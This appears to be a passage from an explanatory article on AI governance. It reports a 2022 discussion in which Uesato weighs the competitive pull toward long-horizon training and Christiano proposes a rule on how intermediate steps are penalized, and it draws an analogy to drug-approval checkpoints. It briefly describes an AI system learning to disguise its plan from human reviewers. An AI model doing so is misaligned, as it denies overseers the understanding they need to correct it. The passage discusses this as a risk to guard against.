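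Even a modest advantage could make companies switch. Jonathan Uesato, another participant in the 2022 discussion, suggested that training for long-range goals might help only about as much as 50% more computing power, and that almost everyone might still do it. Short-horizon systems could remain the norm if researchers, company leaders, regulators and the public agreed that the alternative was more dangerous, but he was unsure how far that would happen. He also warned that a policy of building only short-term systems means little if the definition of "short-term" keeps stretching as AI improves. He proposed a research programme of choosing a long task, then trying to do it using only systems trained over a shorter horizon.

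Christiano wanted AI companies to agree on a narrower rule against penalizing the individual steps people dislike while still rewarding final success. A system trained that way could learn to disguise its plan. The rule would still let companies use long-range planners, but would protect the reviewer's ability to understand what those planners propose.

Drug companies already face some checkpoints that competition can't easily remove. Every company needs permission to begin human trials and again to sell the drug, so those two stops give no company an advantage over the others. The other reviews in the quarterly programme are voluntary, and a company in a hurry can drop them.
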